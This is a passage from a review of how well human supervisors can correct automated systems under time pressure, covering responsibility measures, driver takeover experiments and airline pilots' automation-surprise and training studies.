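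This reply shows that a person with a low share can still be useful, but not that she would catch the rare error, which may come after months of correct recommendations and leave her only seconds to act. Douer and Meyer are right that having a person in the loop is no evidence of control, but we cannot use their measure to determine when a person is worth including.

### Adding time to the model

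Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time. A system that needs the operator's approval and one that only lets her veto can therefore give the same share, because in the model she has the same information in both and always answers. If there is a deadline and she answers too late in all 1,000 cases, the veto system lets all 20 errors through, while the approval system prevents them but also blocks 980 good decisions. The approval system's output then never varies, so H(Z) is zero and the share is undefined.

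They propose to account for time by measuring the rate at which a person transmits information and allowing for her channel capacity, which is the greatest number of bits per second she can transmit reliably. If she could take in and act on two bits a second, she could use at most four bits in two seconds, however much the screen displayed. A share built on this idea would shrink as the available time shrank. It might also stop giving credit for random reversals, which carry no information about the case. But a person who reversed all the good decisions and no others would still transmit a lot of information, so such a measure would not replace the net effect.

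### Judging one past decision

An average over many decisions cannot show how much a person contributed to a single accident. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) keep the human share as the measure for repeated events, calculated from past records, and add two measures for single events. The two new measures apply when the person chose the action. If an automatic brake acted without the driver, Douer and Meyer set the human contribution to zero.

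One of the new measures concerns the information behind the decision. It compares what a rational person would conclude from the machine's output alone, from her own observation alone, and from both together. In their worked example, the machine reports a signal, which on its own implies a 72 percent chance that a signal is present. The person's own reading points strongly the other way and implies a chance of 1 percent. Together they imply 8 percent. Her contribution to the information is:

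D(both, machine) / (D(both, machine) + D(both, person))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and 1 for two that do not overlap. The combined conclusion lies 0.58 from the machine's and about 0.15 from the person's, so she supplied 79 percent of the information, even though the machine is the better detector on average.

The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. An action's score is e raised to the power U(chosen) − U(best), where U is expected value, so the best action always scores 1. In the example, the person rejected the machine's report. Her choice scores 1 because rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting −8.4. Although her override was reasonable, there was in fact a signal, so she replaced a correct decision with a wrong one and lost 20 points. An investigator who knew only the outcome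 might have blamed her.

Because the reasonableness score uses an exponential, it depends on the unit in which payoffs are counted. Accepting scores about one in ten million in this example, but it would score 0.2 if we counted the same payoffs in tens. A more serious problem for emergencies is that the score takes the person's knowledge as given. For the Tempe operator, letting the car drive on could count as reasonable until she looked up from her phone. An investigator would have to ask separately why she knew so little and whether she had time to learn more. Douer and Meyer again leave the effects of limited time to future work.

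### Overrides, reliance and room to act

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show how many of the overrides were right. Both examples had 26 overrides, of which 62 percent were right with ample time and only 23 percent under pressure. If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents, a person's overrides improve the result only when more than half of them are right.

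Researchers who study decision aids use more detailed counts, called measures of appropriate reliance. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) sorts decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first judgement, the machine's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. Two existing measures draw on these patterns. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice. Agreement with the machine alone is a poor measure of reliance, because the person may have held the same view before seeing the advice. In four medical studies with 330 practitioners, agreement reached 81 percent, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely.

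These measures show how the machine's advice affects the person's decisions. The same records can also show how the person changes the result, if we compare the machine's advice with the final decision. An error is corrected when the advice was wrong and the final decision was right, and a decision is spoiled when the advice was right and the final decision was wrong.

High reliance scores do not guarantee a positive net effect. Suppose a machine gets 980 decisions right and 20 wrong. The person reviewing them starts out right on 18 of the machine's 20 errors and keeps her answer on 16 of them. She starts out wrong on 80 of the 980 correct decisions and switches to the machine's answer on 60. She scores 89 percent for self-reliance and 75 percent for AI reliance, but she has corrected 16 decisions and made 20 correct ones wrong.

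Empowerment, a measure from research on artificial agents, is the most information that an agent's possible actions can carry into what it later observes. Roughly speaking, a driver who can reliably bring about any of four results has two bits of empowerment, but has none if every action leads to the same crash.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea for vehicles, robots and pedestrians that share a space. Its measure starts with the set of accelerations that would let one party avoid a collision within a fixed time window. It then calculates how far another party's move shrinks that set, compared with the move that people would normally expect. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves her 40 percent of her safe options, it scores 0.6.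 At a score of 1, she has no safe option left. Applied to a supervisor, such measures would show how quickly useful actions disappear as time runs out, but not whether the supervisor would choose one of them.

### Drawing the effect curve

Measuring the net effect with one amount of available time gives one point on the effect curve. Repeating the measurement with different amounts of time, while keeping everything else the same, gives the other points. The table uses invented figures to continue the example of 1,000 decisions with 20 errors and equal costs.

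| Time available | Errors corrected | Good decisions spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 20 | −14 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 15 seconds | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| 20 seconds | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| 30 seconds | 16 | 10 | +6 |
| 60 seconds | 16 | 10 | +6 |

The curve is close to zero at one second, because the supervisor hardly has time to do anything. It dips below zero when she has enough time to act but too little to judge well, then climbs and levels off at +6. Linear interpolation between the values for 15 and 20 seconds shows that she adds half of the full effect, +3, at about 18 seconds. The same method between 10 and 15 seconds gives a zero crossing at about 14 seconds, and with less time than that the machine does better without her.

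The times at which the effect falls to half its maximum and to zero depend on how much worse an error is than a spoiled decision. If an error is three times as bad, the effect levels off at 38 units as the available time increases. It is half that at about 12 seconds and zero between 5 and 6 seconds. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of corrected and spoiled decisions separately, so that readers who weigh them differently can draw their own curve.

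The half-effect time can differ from the median response time on a time-reliability curve. The two would match if a shortage of time only reduced the number of overrides and not their quality, because corrections and spoiled decisions would then shrink in the same proportion, and half of the effect would remain when half of the responses came in time. In the table, the number of overrides hardly changes between 5 and 60 seconds, but their quality does. A designer who looked only at response times would think that five seconds was enough.

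Finding the half-effect time also requires knowing the full effect. If the longest time tested were 20 seconds, the full effect would appear to be +4 and the half-effect time about 17 seconds. If the person follows wrong advice no matter how much time she has, the curve may never rise above zero, in which case there is no half-effect time.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people who had worked under time pressure once kept performing in much the same way after it was removed. Testing the same people under time pressure first may therefore make their results with ample time misleading.

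The net effect is also hard to measure precisely because it is a small difference between two small counts. With 16 corrections and 10 spoiled decisions, the standard error of the difference is about 5, so a net gain of 6 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 per 1,000 would take about 26,000 decisions at each point on the curve.

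## Driving experiments on taking back control

Researchers have timed drivers taking over from automation in well over a hundred experiments, most of which share a basic design. A volunteer in a driving simulator plays Tetris, reads or watches a video while the car drives itself. A tone, a voice or a vibration then signals her to take over, often because crashed cars block the lane ahead. The time budget is the time from that signal until the car would reach the obstacle if it kept its speed and lane. Takeover time runs from the signal to the driver's first deliberate input, which many researchers define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

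Requests to take back control occur mainly in conditional automation (level 3 on the industry's scale), which lets the driver look away from the road until a request comes. In partial automation (level 2), the driver must watch the road throughout, and a hazard may appear without any request.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from drivers who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. The longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

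In the studies that gave both the mean and the median takeover time, the mean was about 12 percent higher. If takeover times are lognormal, this corresponds to a spread of s = 0.48, and a mean of 2.72 seconds corresponds to a median of 2.4 seconds. The worked example of a time-reliability curve, which uses a median of 2.5 seconds and s = 0.5, is therefore about right for an average takeover experiment.

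Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of each change.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
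| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A request with sound instead of a visual one only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Handheld devices may slow people down mostly because of the movement involved. In another experiment by Zhang's group, moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Age had no consistent effect, although some comparisons were between volunteers aged about 20 and about 70.

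Practice affects how well these averages apply to ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. An owner who has to take over once in several months is closer to a volunteer on her first takeover, who needs about a second longer.

### Why drivers are faster when they have less time

Drivers don't always respond as fast as they can. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from her motivation to do so, a distinction taken from research on ordinary braking. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, but they skip these steps when a collision is close.

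In 2013, Christian Gold and his colleagues tested budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) include the results in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, along with later experiments such as those of Huang and Pitts (2022) and Wu and colleagues (2024). The last column of the table is the budget minus the mean takeover time.

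| Experiment | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 4 s | 1.75 s | 2.25 s |
| | 7 s | 1.79 s | 5.21 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

In Gold's experiment, drivers given two more seconds made their first input 0.8 seconds later, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Huang and Pitts found almost no such delay, so the size of the effect depends on the situation.

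These results support the suspicion that a time-reliability curve measured under relaxed conditions underestimates how many people will act in time in an emergency. A curve with s = 0.48 predicts that 63 percent of drivers will begin to act within 3 seconds when fitted to Gold's 7-second condition, and 84 percent when fitted to the 5-second condition.

However, part of the apparent speed is an artefact. Zhang and colleagues point out that the mean excludes drivers who never reacted, and that no recorded takeover time can be longer than the time to the collision. Suppose drivers have a median takeover time of 2.5 seconds, with s = 0.5, and do not hurry when the budget is short. With no limit, their mean takeover time is 2.8 seconds. With a 3-second budget, about a third of them are too late, and the mean for the rest is only 2.0 seconds. This could explain much of the short mean at 3 seconds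 in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The effect is smaller with longer budgets. In the same example, the mean falls by only 0.2 seconds between a 7-second and a 5-second budget, while Gold's drivers were 0.8 seconds faster with the shorter budget.

In several experiments, including Gold's, drivers with little time to take over or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time may be a sign of danger, because it typically occurs when an evasive manoeuvre is urgent. They measured only how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

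Weaver and DeLucia published a meta-analysis of driving quality after takeovers in 2022. Liang and colleagues cite it as further evidence that the time budget affects the outcome of a takeover as well as how quickly it happens. But researchers do not agree on how to measure quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, some of which conflict. Whether the car hit something is less ambiguous than measures such as the minimum time to collision. Gold's group treated a large minimum as a sign of a good takeover, but other researchers objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

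### Crash rates by time budget

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. All 36 reported takeover times, but only eight reported crash figures. Four of those eight recorded no crashes. In the other four, the crash rate varied from 0 to 60 percent, depending on the time budget, the second task and where the drivers looked.

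Wan and Wu came closest to measuring an effect curve in 2018, when they tested time budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Soares and colleagues report that the probability of a crash levelled off near zero for budgets above 10 seconds. If the simulated car would always have hit the obstacle without the driver, the effect of intervening was close to its maximum from about 10 seconds. Takeover times were only about 2 to 3 seconds, so drivers needed several times as long to reliably avoid a crash as to begin acting.

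One reason for this gap is that the first turn of the wheel only starts the manoeuvre. Li and colleagues (2021) compared takeovers that left 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds before the car reached the limit of its automation, and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. If every driver needs those 4 seconds, a 7-second budget leaves 3 seconds to begin. With a median takeover time of 2.4 seconds and s = 0.48, only about two thirds of drivers would begin in time, compared with 97 percent on a 10-second budget. This calculation is rough, since some manoeuvres take less than 4 seconds and drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, but it shows how a budget more than twice the average takeover time can still be too short for many people.

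The 10-second figure is not a safe minimum for real cars. Wan and Wu used a basic simulator, and Soares and colleagues found that experiments with such simulators, simple scenarios and no second task tended to produce fewer crashes. The right amount of time also depends on speed. In one experiment, 7 seconds suited cars travelling at 100 to 130 km/h but was longer than necessary at 80 km/h.

A driver's attention before the request to take over also affects what she can do in the time available. Zeeb and colleagues sorted drivers into risk groups by how much they looked at the road and in what pattern. The high-risk group collided in 45 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the low-risk group. In three other experiments, drivers with more demanding second tasks took over later and crashed more often.

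### Can a driver have too much time?

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome of a takeover follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. It is poor when the budget is shorter than the takeover time, improves as the budget exceeds that time, and worsens when the budget is needlessly long. They inferred this from the pattern of earlier findings and did not fit it to data, so they give no number of seconds at which the outcome peaks.

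The proposed decline is mainly in the driver's comfort and the efficiency of the takeover, which Liang and colleagues count as part of the outcome. They expect safety to stay high after the peak. For crash avoidance alone, their account implies a curve that rises and levels off, as Wan and Wu's did. Safety could still suffer if drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, or if long warning times make them complacent, but the review offers little direct evidence of how often this happens.

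Most of the experiments could not have detected a decline. The review lists eleven with a recommended budget, and in eight of them the recommendation was the longest budget tested or a longer one. Older drivers in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. The same problem affects an estimate by Liang and colleagues that drivers need about 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They subtracted takeover times from recommended budgets, so the estimate partly reflects which budgets researchers happened to test.

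Liang and colleagues want cars to adapt the time budget to the driver. The car would predict her takeover time from the traffic, her gaze and whether her hands are free, then add a buffer. It would have to make this prediction before requesting a takeover and detect the hazard early enough to allow the extra seconds, so the approach cannot help with hazards the car never detects.

### Watching the object and hitting it

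Drivers of partially automated cars often have to decide for themselves when they need to intervene. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared drivers supervising such a system with drivers in manual control. When a hazard developed, those supervising the system made their first relevant manoeuvre later and were closer to a collision.

Trent Victor and his colleagues studied the same problem with real cars for Volvo. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, and Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed two of them, with 76 drivers, in more detail. Each volunteer sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, though a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The researchers had told the volunteers to supervise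 the car and intervene when necessary, and had explained that it might not handle objects in the lane. They also triggered reminders when someone looked away too long.

The test car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without trouble. Then the vehicle in front suddenly left the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 3 seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object.

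For most of the last 13 seconds before the object, more than 90 percent of the drivers had their eyes on the path ahead, and all but one kept them there throughout the final two seconds. The object first came into view at the top of a crest, about 11 seconds before the drivers would reach it, and stayed visible for about 3 seconds until the vehicle in front hid it again. Half of the drivers had visibly reacted with surprise by about 7.5 seconds before the object.

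The crashes therefore had little to do with failing to look. When asked afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Of the 21 who crashed, seven never put a hand on the wheel, ten never steered, and none braked. All 21 came from the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the object, and none from the 26 who reported low trust. The typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver.

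These ratings do not prove that trust caused the crashes. The drivers gave them after the event, so hitting or missing the object may have influenced their answers. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those who crashed tended to watch the road less in the half hour before, and may have had a poorer sense of how the car was behaving.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help them. Nine of the 30 drivers under this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it, and they steered no earlier. Holding the wheel shortens the movement needed to act on a decision, but these drivers decided late or never decided. The result may not apply to every hazard, because a driver who is already holding the wheel may correct it by reflex if the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

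Without a driver, the test car would have hit the object every time, so the drivers prevented 72 percent of the collisions. On a time-reliability curve, the drivers in the other 28 percent would count as too slow, which implies that almost all of them would succeed with enough time. But a driver who is waiting for the car to act may keep waiting, in which case the effect curve would level off well below complete success.

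### When the car's suggestion may be wrong

A takeover request is normally correct in these experiments, and the driver only has to respond to it. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied what drivers do when the car recommends an action and may be wrong. In the main experiment on time pressure, 54 people watched a simulated drive on a monitor. The car advised them aloud whether to avoid a possible collision, whether to overtake or which route to take, and they chose by pressing a key within 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds.

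To score the choices, the researchers had asked 315 other people to rate, from −10 to 10, how much they would gain or lose from each combination of advice and action. Following the car's advice to avoid a collision averaged 5.6, and ignoring that advice averaged −4.0. The score for a series of choices is the total of these ratings, weighted by the car's stated accuracy, and the optimum is the highest possible total.

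With a time limit of 0.5 seconds, participants scored 49 percent below the optimum. The shortfall was 38 percent with a limit of 1.5 seconds and 24 percent with 2.5 seconds. In a separate experiment without a time limit, participants took about 3.5 seconds on average and fell 15 percent short, though that figure averages over three levels of accuracy.

As time grew shorter, participants followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task and increasingly took the cautious option when overtaking and choosing a route. Neither habit is always harmful, since caution may add only a little delay and following a reliable car is usually sensible. But a driver who follows the car's suggestions by habit will also follow a wrong suggestion not to avoid a collision.

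These percentages measure how well people's choices match the stated preferences of others, given the car's stated accuracy, and are not crash rates. Participants could lose points for rejecting a wrong suggestion if the car was supposed to be reliable. The researchers told them that the car was right 90 percent of the time, but made it right in only half of the trials. The advice concerned things a driver could hardly check, such as a vehicle in her blind spot. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat advice when they have to hurry than of whether they can detect a mistake from what they see on the road.

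Zhang, Hong and colleagues also tried sounding an alarm only in situations where earlier participants had chosen badly. Participants scored 79 percent of the optimum with this selective alarm, 41 percent when the alarm sounded every time and 29 percent when it never did. Only eight people took part, so the result justifies a larger test but doesn't show that selective alarms work.

### What simulators leave out

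Zhang and colleagues suggested in the 2019 meta-analysis that people may see less reason to hurry in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, than on a real road, which would make measured takeover times too long. Fear could also make real drivers overreact, so a faster response on the road would not necessarily be better. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated from manufacturers' records that test drivers on public roads took over in about 1.1 seconds on average, but those drivers faced different situations and had different duties. Simulator experiments are therefore more reliable for comparing two conditions than for measuring exact takeover times. The Volvo experiments used real, moving cars, but the volunteers knew that they were in a test, with a researcher in the back seat and a soft object ahead.

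An hour-long experiment cannot reproduce months of uneventful use. Bourrelly and colleagues found that drivers reacted later and swerved more sharply after a longer period of automated driving. They suggested that frequent takeover requests might counteract the fatigue. Volunteers also expect something to happen, as plant operators do in a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner.

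The evidence is also weak on rare failures. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extremely slow responses, slower than even the slowest one in 100,000, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. Their meta-analysis covered 4,556 people, far too few to show how often that happens.

Simulators also cannot show what a real car would have done without its driver, because the experimenter decides that in advance. If the simulated car is programmed to drive into an obstacle, every successful takeover counts as a prevented crash. A real car might brake by itself, as Volvo's emergency system probably would have done in Tempe, and the driver's takeover would then make less difference. In most of these experiments, the automation has already reached its limit when the driver takes over, so the results include errors that drivers correct but almost no cases where drivers override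 a good decision and make things worse. To measure how often that happens, researchers would have to include drives in which the car was handling the situation correctly and count the harmful takeovers.

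## Cockpit and control-room experiments on automation surprise

Drivers in most takeover experiments get a signal when they need to act, but airline pilots often get none, because the automation is working as designed but doing something they did not expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied such cases in the 1990s. They first collected pilots' accounts of trouble with the flight management system, the computer that stores an airliner's route and can steer the aircraft along it, and then tested pilots in a simulator.

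*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) summarises a pattern in this work in which the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, pilots don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. Pilots discover the mismatch with their expectations only when the aircraft behaves strangely, after they have already lost some of the time available to respond.

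### A mode error, step by step

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a machine but is wrong in its current mode, such as typing a password with caps lock on. An autopilot has many modes. In heading mode, it holds a compass direction the pilot has dialled in. In lateral navigation mode (LNAV), it follows the route stored in the flight management system.

One airline pilot described what can happen when the crew forgets the difference between LNAV, which follows the stored route, and heading mode, which keeps the aircraft flying in a set direction. The aircraft is approaching the runway in LNAV when the crew enters a new approach, perhaps because the runway has changed. The new approach starts at a point the aircraft has already passed, so the aircraft turns round and flies back towards it. In heading mode, the same keystrokes would have changed the stored route but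 not the aircraft's direction.

To correct this, the pilot must notice the turn, realise that the new route caused it, not a fault, and then select heading mode or steer by hand. The pilot who told the story knew why the aircraft was turning and was surprised for only "a fraction of a second". Someone who knew the system less well would have to work out the cause while the aircraft flew away from the runway.

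### How often surprises happen

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how common automation surprises are in ordinary service. They asked about the last time each pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" They estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, or roughly one every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month.

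Fewer than 10 percent of these events led to an undesired aircraft state, such as the wrong altitude or speed, and only one damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has an event serious enough to report once every one to three years. An airline with 1,000 pilots could expect about 3,000 surprises a year and up to 300 undesired states. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

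The survey also bears on why surprises happen. One theory is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. Another is that they keep checking it but interpret what they see to fit their existing understanding of the situation, until the mismatch is too large to ignore. The difference matters when time is short, because an alarm can help a pilot who isn't looking but does much less for one who can't make sense of what he sees.

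*Models of Automation Surprise* used the survey to compare the two theories and favoured the second. Of the pilots who answered, 89 percent noticed the surprise themselves, while an alarm alerted 7 percent and a colleague 5 percent. In 59 percent of cases, the pilot's trust in the automation did not change afterwards. But pilots cannot report surprises they never noticed, so the survey probably overstates how well they detect them.

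The evidence on causes is weaker still. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of cases, and *Models of Automation Surprise* interprets this as the pilots' failure to understand the system, on the grounds that aircraft systems are highly reliable. If the pilots were right about the malfunctions, these answers support neither theory. Pilots named too much trust as a cause in 38 of 180 cases (21 percent), so complacency seems to play some part.

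### Startle, surprise and confusion

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) distinguish startle from surprise in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, though people often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person perceives and what she expected. A bang can startle a pilot even if she knew it was coming, while a slow drift off course can surprise her without startling her. She may become confused if she cannot explain the mismatch.

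Startle causes a sharp rise in stress, which can impair thinking and the control of movement, so it can delay the physical action even when the pilot knows what to do. Surprise mainly delays understanding. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* sets out the theory that Landman and colleagues use, in which pilots interpret events through learned structures of knowledge called "frames". When events don't fit the frame, the pilot has to find another before she can choose the right action. Stress makes finding one harder, so a startled pilot may also take longer to get over her surprise. Confusion delays the decision because she has no explanation to base it on.

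Surprise can also make people act too soon. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. When the emergencies matched those in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

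The pilots clearly had the skills to deal with these emergencies. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills give no practice in recognising an emergency, because pilots already know what is coming. But the unfamiliar versions may have been harder to recognise as well as less expected. The researchers also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

Landman and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of surprise on how pilots recover from an aerodynamic stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recoveries in a simulator. Each then went through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without.

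In the run with a warning, the researchers told the pilot that the aircraft would stall when it crossed a landmark. In the surprise run, the pilot believed that a new part of the experiment, on spatial disorientation, had begun. Just as the stall started, the researchers asked him to look away and rate how sick he felt. A tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the trim to push the nose up.

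Landman and colleagues checked whether pilots followed four parts of the standard stall recovery: disconnecting the automatic throttle early, pushing the nose down first, keeping the load on the wings low enough to end the stall, and using the trim. When the stall came as a surprise, the share of pilots who met each criterion fell by 25 to 50 percent. Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer criteria than they did when warned, and none met more. The average drop was 1.35 of the four criteria.

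Yet all 20 pilots recovered in both runs, without a dramatic loss of height or excessive speed. Surprise made the recoveries less correct but did not change the outcome, presumably because the pilots had enough height for an imperfect recovery. The same mistakes could matter much more close to the ground, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not fully isolate the effect of surprise, since the pilots reported being more startled too, and looking away from the instruments may have delayed some of them.

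Diagnosing a less obvious problem can take far longer than the two or three seconds a driver typically needs to begin a takeover. In an Airbus A320 simulator, airline pilots took an average of 43 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed readings, and test pilots took 23 seconds. Only 16 pilots took part, so these averages are rough, but they suggest experience with unusual flight conditions can help pilots react sooner.

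### More automation, worse failures

Bainbridge argued that monitoring erodes skill, which implies that pilots who mostly watch the autopilot will fly badly by hand. Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots mostly retained their aircraft control and instrument scanning skills, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. These results support Bainbridge's claims about understanding more than those about manual skill.

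A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey covered 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. More automation improved performance and tended to reduce people's workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. For instance, an aid that highlights an abnormal pressure leaves the operator to decide what to do, while one that recommends which valve to close selects the action.

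Onnasch and her colleagues summarised the effects by their statistical significance, so their analysis is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size in errors or seconds. Whether more automation is worthwhile also depends on how often it fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that more automation reduces losses in normal operation from 10 units an hour to 6, but raises the loss from each failure from 100 units to 300. It then saves 4 units an hour and adds 200 per failure, so it reduces total losses if it fails less than once every 50 hours, even though people handle each failure worse.

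Some control-room researchers also conclude that when automation is reliable, additional human intervention may be unnecessary or even harmful, because it adds delays and errors. But showing this requires comparing the automation's decisions before and after people correct them, not just comparing more and less automation.

In *Reliability or ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) report an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic rather than running a control room. In one arrangement, an AI system marked the objects and a person checked its answers. In the other, the person answered first, and the AI's answer prompted a second look if the two disagreed. Söffker and Shyshova conclude that the AI alone, with an error rate of 11 percent, did better than people alone or either kind of team.

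That 11 percent is not comparable with the error rates for people. It comes from average precision, a standard score for object detection on a set of labelled images, and not from counting the AI's mistakes in the decisions that people checked. The counts from the experiment itself point the other way for the arrangement in which the AI went first:

| Person's response to the AI | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
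|---|---|---|
| Agreed with it | 2,213 | 295 |
| Changed its answer | 496 | 386 |

If each case had one right answer, the AI must have been wrong in the 496 cases where a person changed its answer to the right one and in the 295 where the person agreed with a wrong answer. That makes at least 791 errors in 3,390 decisions, or 23 percent. After the human changes, 681 answers were wrong, or 20 percent. On this reading, people changed many right answers to wrong ones but corrected more wrong ones, so their net effect was positive.

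Teams in which the person answered first did worse, getting 32 percent of final answers wrong. Changes attributed to the AI led to a right answer in 169 cases and a wrong one in 574. The harm in this arrangement therefore came largely from the AI's changes to people's answers.

### Training and displays

Casner's pilots dealt perfectly with the emergencies they had practised, so these failures in rare emergencies may be partly due to what pilots practise. A later simulator experiment tested whether less predictable training would help.

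Twenty airline pilots learned to handle engine and rudder failures in a light twin-propeller aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Ten knew what would fail and practised each failure in repeated, nearly identical runs. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with different timing and wind, and at first knew only that something would go wrong. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

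The test combined the failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. With uneven power at low speed, an aircraft can roll harder than the controls can counteract, so the pilots had to manage speed and power carefully to land. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Of the other eight, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in flight.

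An improvement from 20 to 90 percent is very large, but the groups were so small that the true gain could be between about 27 and 86 percentage points. The test also came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

The pilots with varied training succeeded without identifying the problem faster. They named the engine failure after 22 seconds on average, compared with 20.5 for the predictable group. But they used less power as the aircraft slowed to the critical speed, 19 percent of the maximum compared with 56 percent. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made the roll worse. Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' understanding of what to do.

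The varied training taught pilots to handle uneven power, but there is little sign that it made them better at dealing with surprises in general. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted from the true speed, a fault that neither group had practised. Both groups took around two minutes to identify it, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

Another approach is to train a response that works before the crew understands the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment in which some crews had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice with a fixed sequence: bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80 percent, level the wings, and only then analyse what is wrong. The drill aims to put the aircraft in a steady state so that the crew has longer to think, though it does not make diagnosis faster. Bainbridge similarly hoped that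 operators could gain time with practised responses.

In a survey about the Reset Method, a technique for recovering from startle and surprise, 239 airline pilots felt that it prepared them mentally and reduced their stress. Their opinions are encouraging but do not show how many more emergencies would end safely if pilots used the method.

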